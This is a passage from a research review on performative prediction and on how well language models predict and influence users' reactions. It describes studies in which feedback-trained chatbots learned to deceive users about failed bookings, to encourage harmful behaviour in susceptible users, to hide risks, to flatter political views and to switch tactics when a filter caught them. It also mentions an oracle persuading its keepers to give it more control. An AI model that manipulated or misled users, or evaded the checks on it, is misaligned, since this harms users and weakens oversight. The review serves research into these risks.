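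It is not always obvious whether a system trained by trial and error predicts its effects. One version might store the average error for each announcement. If it has stored 0.20 for an announcement of 1, anyone who knows how the error is calculated can infer that 80% of campaigns succeed after that announcement. The stored errors therefore implicitly contain the rule linking announcements to success rates. Another version might only adjust how often it makes each announcement, and keep no record from which to recover the rule. Researchers looking inside the two systems for effect predictions could reach opposite conclusions, although both systems announce 1.

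### How often accuracy and score come apart

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. So is the logarithmic score, which language models maximise when they learn to predict text. Honesty is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast does not influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it.

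*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops the assumption that forecasts have no influence on outcomes and shows that, for yes-or-no forecasts, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best one when forecasts have no influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases like the crowdfunding campaign, where exactly one accurate forecast exists but an inaccurate one scores better.

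They also showed that these cases are typical. If someone picks the relationship between forecast and outcome at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the probability is zero that a forecast strictly between the extremes will be both accurate and the best-scoring one. The crowdfunding example shows why. Raising the announcement from 0.60 to 0.62 raises the true probability to 0.61. The penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the 0.01 gap, or only 0.0001, while the gain from a more predictable result is 0.0021. A slight exaggeration adds almost no penalty, so it improves the score whenever it makes the outcome even a little more predictable.

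The exaggeration can be large only if the forecast strongly affects the outcome. With squared error and two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by at most half the slope of the relationship between the forecast and the true probability. In the crowdfunding example, the slope is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated relationships. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is large enough to matter to someone relying on the forecast. But these were toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a real answerer's forecasts would affect events.

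Changing the scoring rule offers only limited help. Chan found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but the result assumes particular relationships between forecasts and outcomes. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the gap arbitrarily small, but the stakes then vary enormously. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3, and a few cents when it is near 1/2. They also proved that with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every relationship of a given strength.

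Some forecasts have several fixed points, and the best-scoring announcement may then lead to a bad outcome. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. With squared error, announcing that a run is certain scores best. It makes the true probability about 0.95 and the expected error about 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 0.1, which makes a run much less likely. The informed forecaster would therefore help to cause a bank run, as would the trial-and-error forecaster once it had tried enough alternatives.

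The refitted forecaster could also end up there. Its announcements drift up to 0.9 if the first is slightly above 0.6, and down to 0.1 if it is slightly below. The starting point, not the forecaster's score, determines which outcome it helps bring about. This is safer than optimising for predictability, but it still leaves the bank's customers at risk.

These forecasters correspond to different training methods. Most methods use the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as the forecast changes. In the crowdfunding example, if a method treats the result as given, the slope is 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.6, so training pushes the forecast towards 0.6. If the method allows for the forecast's influence on the result, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, so training pushes the forecast up to 1. According to an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring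 rules*, gradient descent on the observed outcomes treats the result as given and leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, allow for the forecast's influence and lead towards the best-scoring forecast. So does learning a table of the average score for each forecast.

Developers could accidentally bring back the second kind of pressure by training forecasters with many different settings and keeping whichever has the lowest total error over a long period of use. Even if each forecaster learns only from observed outcomes, this selection favours any that happen to make the world more predictable.

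Users can distort a system's forecasts without any such pressure. Byrnes describes people who secretly watch a system's forecasts of share prices. When it predicts a rise, they buy, which helps push the price up, but when it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Its model of the market becomes inaccurate because it leaves out the people acting on the forecasts. In this case, telling the system about its influence could make its model more accurate.

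### Scores that depend on the user's reaction

In reward training, the score depends from the start on people's reactions, or on a learned model's prediction of them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying the incentives such a setup creates. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its score.

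A diagram for the sleep supplement question needs three nodes: the answer, the user's belief about whether the product works, and the user's rating. One arrow runs from the answer to the belief, and another runs from the belief to the rating. A third runs directly from the answer to the rating, because users also reward qualities like clarity. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the belief if changing the belief is a way to get a better rating.

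To test for this incentive, Everitt and colleagues ask whether the expected score would change if the belief responded to a different answer and everything else stayed the same. In symbols, where U is the score, X is the belief and d is some other answer, the incentive exists if

E[U, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

for every policy that achieves the best possible score. Suppose 80% of users believe in the supplement after the selling answer and 20% after the plain one. Believers give a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5, and the two answers are equally clear. The selling answer then earns a thumbs-up 82% of the time. If users received the selling answer but formed the beliefs that they would have formed after the plain one, the figure would be 58%. The selling answer's advantage comes entirely from what it does to beliefs.

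Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows this kind of incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable in question, to the score. Text prediction on a fixed dataset has no such path through a reader, because no arrow leads from the model's prediction to the reader's beliefs. In their example, a recommender system shows posts that influence the user's opinions, which then affect clicks. To remove the path, they suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender would still try to show appealing posts, but changing the user's opinions would no longer help it. The separate model must predict clicks for the original user, not for one whom earlier posts have already changed. Consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the system's outputs cause in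 the world, would remove all such paths.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and drawing one requires knowing the causal relationships. An incentive also does not imply that a system predicts its effects, since the system could simply repeat the behavior that scored best, as the trial-and-error forecaster does.

### Training on users' approval

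Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it is trained on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

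| Setting | What users reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking failed, which they cannot see for themselves | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The enjoyable short-term results if they go ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
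| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot mostly behaved well, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions hinted that these susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when no one was described as gullible, so other cues were enough. Training with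 paid raters offers less opportunity for such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

The targeting shows that the chatbot used information about the user, which is evidence of a user model, but it does not show that the chatbot predicted how the user would react. The training method found better-scoring replies only by random sampling. Occasionally the chatbot would have produced a slightly more encouraging reply, a dependent user would have approved, and training would have made such replies more likely in conversations with similar cues. The trial-and-error forecaster learns the same way, except that the chatbot learned different behaviour for different audiences. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Still, the experiment cannot rule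 out that the chatbot predicted its effects, because Llama had already learned a lot about people from its training text, and this later training may have drawn on an existing ability to anticipate their reactions.

The chatbot's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it intended to influence users. When Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained chatbots to reason privately before replying, it often expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good. This would be evidence of intent if the reasoning showed how the chatbot chose its replies. But the training had not involved any written reasoning, and the chatbot found a justification for whatever the training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, so the reasoning could also be a rationalisation of a habit. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would be more informative.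 Researchers could tell the chatbot, in several unfamiliar ways, that a susceptible user had already submitted a final rating, and see whether it still encouraged harm.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was worse at spotting. Selection alone could have caused this switch, because the filter removed one rewarded kind of reply and left another in place. The chatbot need not have worked out how to avoid getting caught, as a human who switched tactics like this probably would have.

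Adding ordinary safety examples also did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. The chatbots did score better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests had already often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues call the simulated feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. Their results show what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. The conversations were also very short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour did not get much worse. Random sampling is unlikely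 to produce a long sequence of replies that works only as a whole, so an ability to predict the user's reactions should help most in longer conversations.

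## How well can language models predict people's reactions to a statement?

Language models are much better at identifying what people believe than at predicting what they will do as a result.

### From a belief to an action

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay. The right answers are "no", "pay" and "yes", because shoppers can't see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues kept words like "sees" and "thinks" out of the stories, so the model has to infer who knows what.

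They have since added newer models to the results. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing, so it must come from a consistent mistake. The models seem to predict what characters will do as if the characters had all the information the models were given. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox and doesn't know that a venomous snake is hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control.

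A system that made this mistake about the sleep supplement would underestimate how much its answer could mislead the user. Because it has the information that the trials found little benefit, it might predict that the user will act on that information, even after reading an answer that mentions the trials only in the last line.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with a little extra training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%.

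So the model often fails to use information that it can already produce. Gu and colleagues found the same in larger models by including each model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. A model that reasons before it replies could write this kind of reminder itself. It might not do so, however, since a general instruction to think step by step helped much less, raising GPT-4o's score to only 62.8% and slightly lowering that of Llama-3.1-405B.

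The size of the gap depends on the test. Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% and 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Saxena and colleagues found gaps of less than 9 percentage points for the same model on a different set of stories. The three models Saxena and colleagues tested are also small, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. The problem persisted in GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, but neither team tested the leading models of late 2026. Mary also isn't reacting to anything she has been told, so experiments that measure how real people change their minds are closer to the situation of a system answering a user's question.

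### Predicting a change of mind

In Shen and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden aim, each of the 1,035 participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One statement was about whether paid mental health tools work better than free practices. Four language models then predicted the second rating from the conversation and the first rating.

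The predicted and actual shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the actual shifts, and 0 would mean no such relationship. GPT-4o, which had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, did best.

The models were much worse at predicting the size of a shift. Their average error was between 14 and 17 points. The average participant moved by almost 16 points in either direction, so always predicting no change would have been about as accurate. GPT-4o beat that simple forecast by about a point and a half, while Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than it. On average, GPT-4o's predicted shifts were 1.3 points too low, Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 2.1 points too high and Llama's were 2.8 points too high.

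Even these modest results may overstate how well the models predict reactions, because the models had access to the participants' messages. Someone who is starting to agree with the chatbot may say so in the conversation. A system deciding what to say next has only the messages the user sent before that answer.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, removed that advantage. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their views again. Six models received each person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, plus the same comments, and predicted the new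 rating.

| Model | Average size of error | Average of (actual − predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest errors but almost no bias on average, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Only Llama had a statistically clear bias. A researcher who looked only at averages would therefore have passed five of the six models, including GPT-5 Mini, which was often wrong about individuals.

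All six models predicted too many small shifts in people's views. Real participants often kept their original view, and those who changed it tended to move further than the models predicted. Pohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models trained to follow instructions may tend to take an action whenever a prompt mentions it as an option.

For an answerer that wants to pick the most effective argument, the models' rankings of the comments matter more. Each participant ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and so did the model simulating that participant. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

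τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Random rankings average 0, and the models' averages were between −0.04 and 0.02. The participants disagreed a lot about which comments were convincing, but each model gave much the same ranking regardless of whom it was simulating. This suggests that the models couldn't predict which argument a particular person would find convincing. It doesn't prove that they would have picked ineffective arguments, because people may misjudge what convinced them.

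The models' predictions also depended heavily on knowing each person's starting view. When the models had to guess that view from the person's profile, all six guessed badly, and their predictions of the final view became significantly biased. A question-answering system would therefore need to learn what the user already thinks, perhaps from the question's wording or by asking.

Giving the models a profile of the person improved their predictions little in either experiment. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality details from the prompts for three models and saw no consistent change in accuracy. These details hardly predicted how the real participants changed their minds, so a model could gain little from them. Among Shen and colleagues' four models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly benefited from a profile, and its correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

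A profile may even encourage stereotyping. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-generated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Digital twins, which are models built to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views, according to a study described in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026). But an assistant with a memory might have months of a user's conversations to draw on, far more than the profiles in Shen's and Pohl's experiments contained.

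### Choosing between two answers

Suppose an answerer drafts two answers, predicts how far each would move the user towards some belief, and sends the one with the larger predicted effect. Suppose also that the true and predicted differences between the drafts follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of r. The answerer then picks the more effective draft with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

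This comes to 63% for a correlation of 0.4, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5.

The benefit also depends on how many drafts there are and how much their effects differ. If the true effects of possible answers on this user have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gain over sending a random draft is r × 5 × m. For n drafts, m is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

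| Number of drafts | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 | Gain with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 12.5 points |

A model that predicts reactions poorly but chooses from a hundred drafts could influence a user more than a model that predicts them perfectly but chooses from two, provided that the weaker model's predictions are as accurate for unusual drafts as for ordinary ones.

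However, the correlations from Shen and colleagues' experiment may not apply here. They compare different people in different conversations, while a question-answering system has to compare possible answers for one person. Somebody who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, so a model could achieve some correlation using only the starting ratings, without any information about the effects of words.

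The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides a closer test. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair respond to the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models took the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately.

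The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so the models were right 54% to 59% of the time. If GPT-5.5 had to pick the successful reply from each pair, tossing a coin whenever it had judged both the same way, it would also be right 59% of the time. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.3.

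A more detailed judgement than yes or no might have given better results, and some replies without a delta may have persuaded the poster anyway. But the forum is public, so the models may have seen some of these discussions in training. Pohl and colleagues, who took their comments from the same forum, point out that this would make models look better at predicting people than they are.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models mistakenly favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, although replies that brought in new words and ideas tended to persuade people. They also gave too little weight to purely emotional appeals and too much to claims of expertise or personal experience.

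The wording of the task also affected which errors the model made. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked. Its total error rate stayed around 46%, so changing its role made it harder to convince but not noticeably better at telling good replies from bad ones.

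Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, had two Llama models read unfinished discussions on the forum and estimate the probability of a delta. The larger model's average squared error was 0.312, whereas it would have been about 0.23 if the model had predicted the overall success rate every time. Rescaling the model's estimates with a small amount of data reduced its error to 0.238, still slightly worse than the constant prediction.

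A few general facts about rhetoric were more useful. The researchers labelled the strategies in each reply and found that replies were more likely to succeed if they conceded a point or showed empathy, and more likely to fail if they attacked the poster's assumptions. An answerer that made a habit of conceding something first might become more persuasive.

### Simulating the reader's beliefs

Another approach is to represent the reader's beliefs explicitly and calculate how each message changes them. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first recorded people's beliefs after every message from GPT-5, which was trying to persuade them. Across 84 conversations, about half the people barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly returned to their original views, a pattern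 that measuring beliefs only before and after a conversation would miss.

The researchers then built a simulated reader around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities and links between them. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the claim that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims. The network raises or lowers the probabilities of the relevant beliefs based on how strong each claim is and what kind of appeal, such as logic or emotion, the simulated reader responds to. The language model then writes the reader's reply.

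Another language model scored the resulting conversations for how human they seemed. The network-based reader scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the reader scored 65. But a simulated reader with a high score may still fail to predict how a particular person would react.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues also tested this, using people's starting beliefs about one proposition to predict their beliefs afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the ordinary simulation, and 0.151 for predictions based on the results of other people with similar starting beliefs. These differences are too small to show that the network is better. They also suggest that much of a person's reaction can't be predicted from their starting beliefs, so some of the models' errors in all these experiments may be unavoidable.

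A more serious problem with the ordinary simulation was that repetition alone could persuade it. The researchers tested a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. It shifted the views of simulated readers without the network more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition shifted the reader's view by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than 0.01. The network-based reader responded less to repetition than to arguments.

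An answerer that tests its drafts on an ordinary simulated user might therefore choose messages that work on the simulation but fail on people. The risk is greater when it has many drafts to choose from, because it will tend to pick the ones its simulation gets most wrong. However, the researchers tested the repetitive persuader only on simulated readers, so they have not shown how real people would respond.

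### Predicting average effects

Language models are much better at predicting how a message will affect people on average. For their 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 476 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to the text in each version of an experiment, then compared the responses across versions to predict the effects. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 on one large experiment, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

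The version published in *Nature* two years later, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), confirmed the main finding. The correlation remained high for studies that had not appeared before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain it. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. It was also less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies, where it did about as well as experts' combined forecasts.

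*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) extended this to newer models and other kinds of experiment. The models made forecasts from the plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For 862 effects from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. Many of these studies concern programmes and policies, such as school phone bans, so they are weaker evidence about reactions to a statement than the survey experiments are.

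Average effects are easier to predict than individual reactions because individual differences largely cancel out. Suppose the average effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 3 points, while individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22, about the same as in Shen and colleagues' data. If a forecaster knew every message's exact average effect, its predictions would correlate perfectly with those averages but only at 3/22, or about 0.14, with the individual shifts. In an experiment with 1,000 people per message, individual differences would typically move each measured average by only 22/√1000, or about 0.7 points, so the same forecaster would still predict the measured averages very well.

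A model can accurately predict the average for a whole population and still be wrong about the averages for groups within it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against trusting simulated participants just because their answers look realistic. It found that the models' errors differed between groups, such as people on the political left and right.

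### What different kinds of manipulation would need

Predicting average reactions may be enough for large-scale manipulation. In the supplement example, an answerer that could roughly predict average purchase rates could identify the selling answer as the one that brings in more money. It could then send that answer to everyone without predicting which users it would sway. GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects would rarely matter, as long as it ranked the answers correctly. This would still be effect prediction, because the answerer would predict each user's reaction by treating that user as typical.

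An answerer that adapted its sales pitch to different groups would need to predict the average effect within each group, and the evidence that language models can do this is weaker. If it relied on exaggerated differences between groups, it might do worse than an answerer that used the same pitch for everybody. In reward training, however, real reactions can correct a mistaken stereotype.

To choose the argument that will persuade a particular person, a model has to compare several answers to the same user, and GPT-5.5 was right in these comparisons only 59% of the time. A model could partly make up for this by asking about the user's views during the conversation, since knowing someone's starting view improved predictions far more than knowing their demographic details. How well models predict reactions to other people's comments doesn't show whether they ask such questions when trying to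 persuade someone.

Manipulating someone over a long conversation requires harder predictions, because each reply changes the beliefs that the next prediction has to start from. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may therefore build up in simulations of several rounds. But a system talking to a real person can correct its predictions after every message, so it has to predict several messages ahead only when an early reply makes sense solely as preparation for a later one.

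The oracle that tries to persuade its keeper to give it more control needs the most accurate individual predictions. It may have only one listener and one attempt, in which case an argument that persuades 40% of people would probably fail. The same argument would be much more dangerous if the oracle could approach many keepers or try again without arousing suspicion. With ten independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

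## Do models represent the user's reaction while they answer?

In the experiments on predicting reactions, researchers asked a model how somebody would respond to a text. An assistant answering a question about a sleep supplement gets no such request, so it might not predict the user's reaction even if it can. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity while it answers, or find some other output that would reveal a prediction. This kind of work has produced good evidence that models represent the user, but much less evidence that they predict the user's reaction.

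### Reading and editing the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat window with a panel that showed what the chatbot, the openly available LLaMa2Chat-13B, had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train the probes behind the panel, they needed conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given type. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the end of each conversation and trained the probes on the chatbot's internal activity at the last word. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

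To test whether this information affected the chatbot's answers, they steered the activity towards one kind of user or its opposite. For each attribute, they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared the two answers and matched them to the right kinds of user 93% to 100% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, for example, the chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after an edit towards low socioeconomic status it wrote that there were no direct flights. A user model can therefore lead a chatbot to mislead someone, but there is no evidence in the experiment that the chatbot predicted what the user would do with the wrong information.

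Imaginary users may be more stereotyped than real ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on artificial cues about the user, such as a sentence stating the attribute, transfer badly to natural conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar artificial prompts to Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.43 on what the model inferred from natural conversations. Their own method, Belief Self-Distillation, avoids artificial cues by using what the model itself infers from existing conversations. The "beliefs" are probabilities that the model gives to statements about the user, which may be wrong. The method has four steps:

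1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for example whether the user is sceptical or trusting of AI. The researchers record the probability of each option, averaged over several wordings and orderings.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation without the questions. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activity at the last token from 4,096 numbers to a vector of 128.
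3. A second copy, the student, receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B converts the vector back to full size and adds it to the student's activity.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's probabilities are close to those from the first step. Both copies stay frozen, meaning that their own parameters never change.

The vector is v = A·h(teacher), and the student's activity changes from h(student) to h(student) + B·v. If b is the original probability of an option and b′ is the student's, training minimises the sum of b × log(b/b′) over the options, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, with two options, if the model gave "trusting" 70% and the student gives it 50%, the sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08.

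The student is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. The teacher produced those numbers without access to the questions, which suggests that the model had inferred something about the user before any questions were asked.

The researchers then edited the vector to see whether the inferred attributes matter. To make the model treat a sceptical user as trusting, they took the average vector for users it considered trusting, subtracted the average for sceptical ones, and added the difference to the model's activity through B. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Ordinary steering, which uses the uncompressed activity, changed 21%, and random directions changed 13%. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models.

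However, the edits also changed 37% of the answers about attributes they did not target. If an edit to the user's trust in AI changed what the model wrote about the supplement, researchers couldn't be sure that the change in trust was the cause.

These percentages also describe answers to researchers' questions about the user, rather than answers to the user. Holmov and colleagues tested answers to users who made harmful requests, which Llama refused 98% of the time. When they edited Llama's representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign and left the request unchanged, the refusal rate fell to 62%. Editing the inferred gender had about as much effect as a random edit. But the directions for intent, trust, tolerance of errors and a hostile style of conversation were almost the same, so the drop may have come from changing something broader than intent, such as how friendly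 the user seems to Llama.

Several of the 13 attributes in the study, such as income, emotional state, and whether the user prefers anecdotes or empirical evidence, would help somebody sell a supplement. But all 13 describe the user as they are now, not how they would react to an answer.

Researchers could adapt Belief Self-Distillation to look for effect prediction. They would ask the model whether the user would buy after reading a particular draft, then check whether a vector taken while the model was writing that draft encoded the answer. The choice of questions matters because, as Holmov and colleagues acknowledge, the beliefs researchers ask about shape the vector.

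Their three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but larger models also represent their users. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions often mention traits of the user that the conversation only implies, such as occupation. They also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

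Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, separated the user's state from the answer the model was preparing. They found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity for 171 emotions, then measured activity along these directions on messages where the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply, such as one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activity at the last token before the reply. Activity at that last token predicted the emotional tone of the reply's opening words better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

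So Claude represents something about its answer before writing it, and keeps this distinct from the user's present mood. The experiment did not measure whether Claude also represents the mood the user will be in after reading the answer. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report separate representations of the emotions of the person speaking and of the other person in the conversation, who is the user while Claude is answering. If the representation of the user's emotions shifted toward sadness as Claude wrote bad news, before the user had replied, that would be evidence that Claude predicts how its answer will affect the user.

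### Writing the user's next message

Models can also be tested without access to their internal activity. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question, then inserted the marker that opens a user's turn and let the same model keep writing. If training has taught a model to anticipate how people respond to its answers, the message it writes should respond to the answer. For example, after GLM-4.7 had written a short and a long cover letter, it wrote a user's message complaining that the short one was too long. The researchers call messages that respond to the answer "genuine follow-ups" and used another language model to identify them, which agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time.

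The study covered 11 models, including eight sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows results for five of these on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

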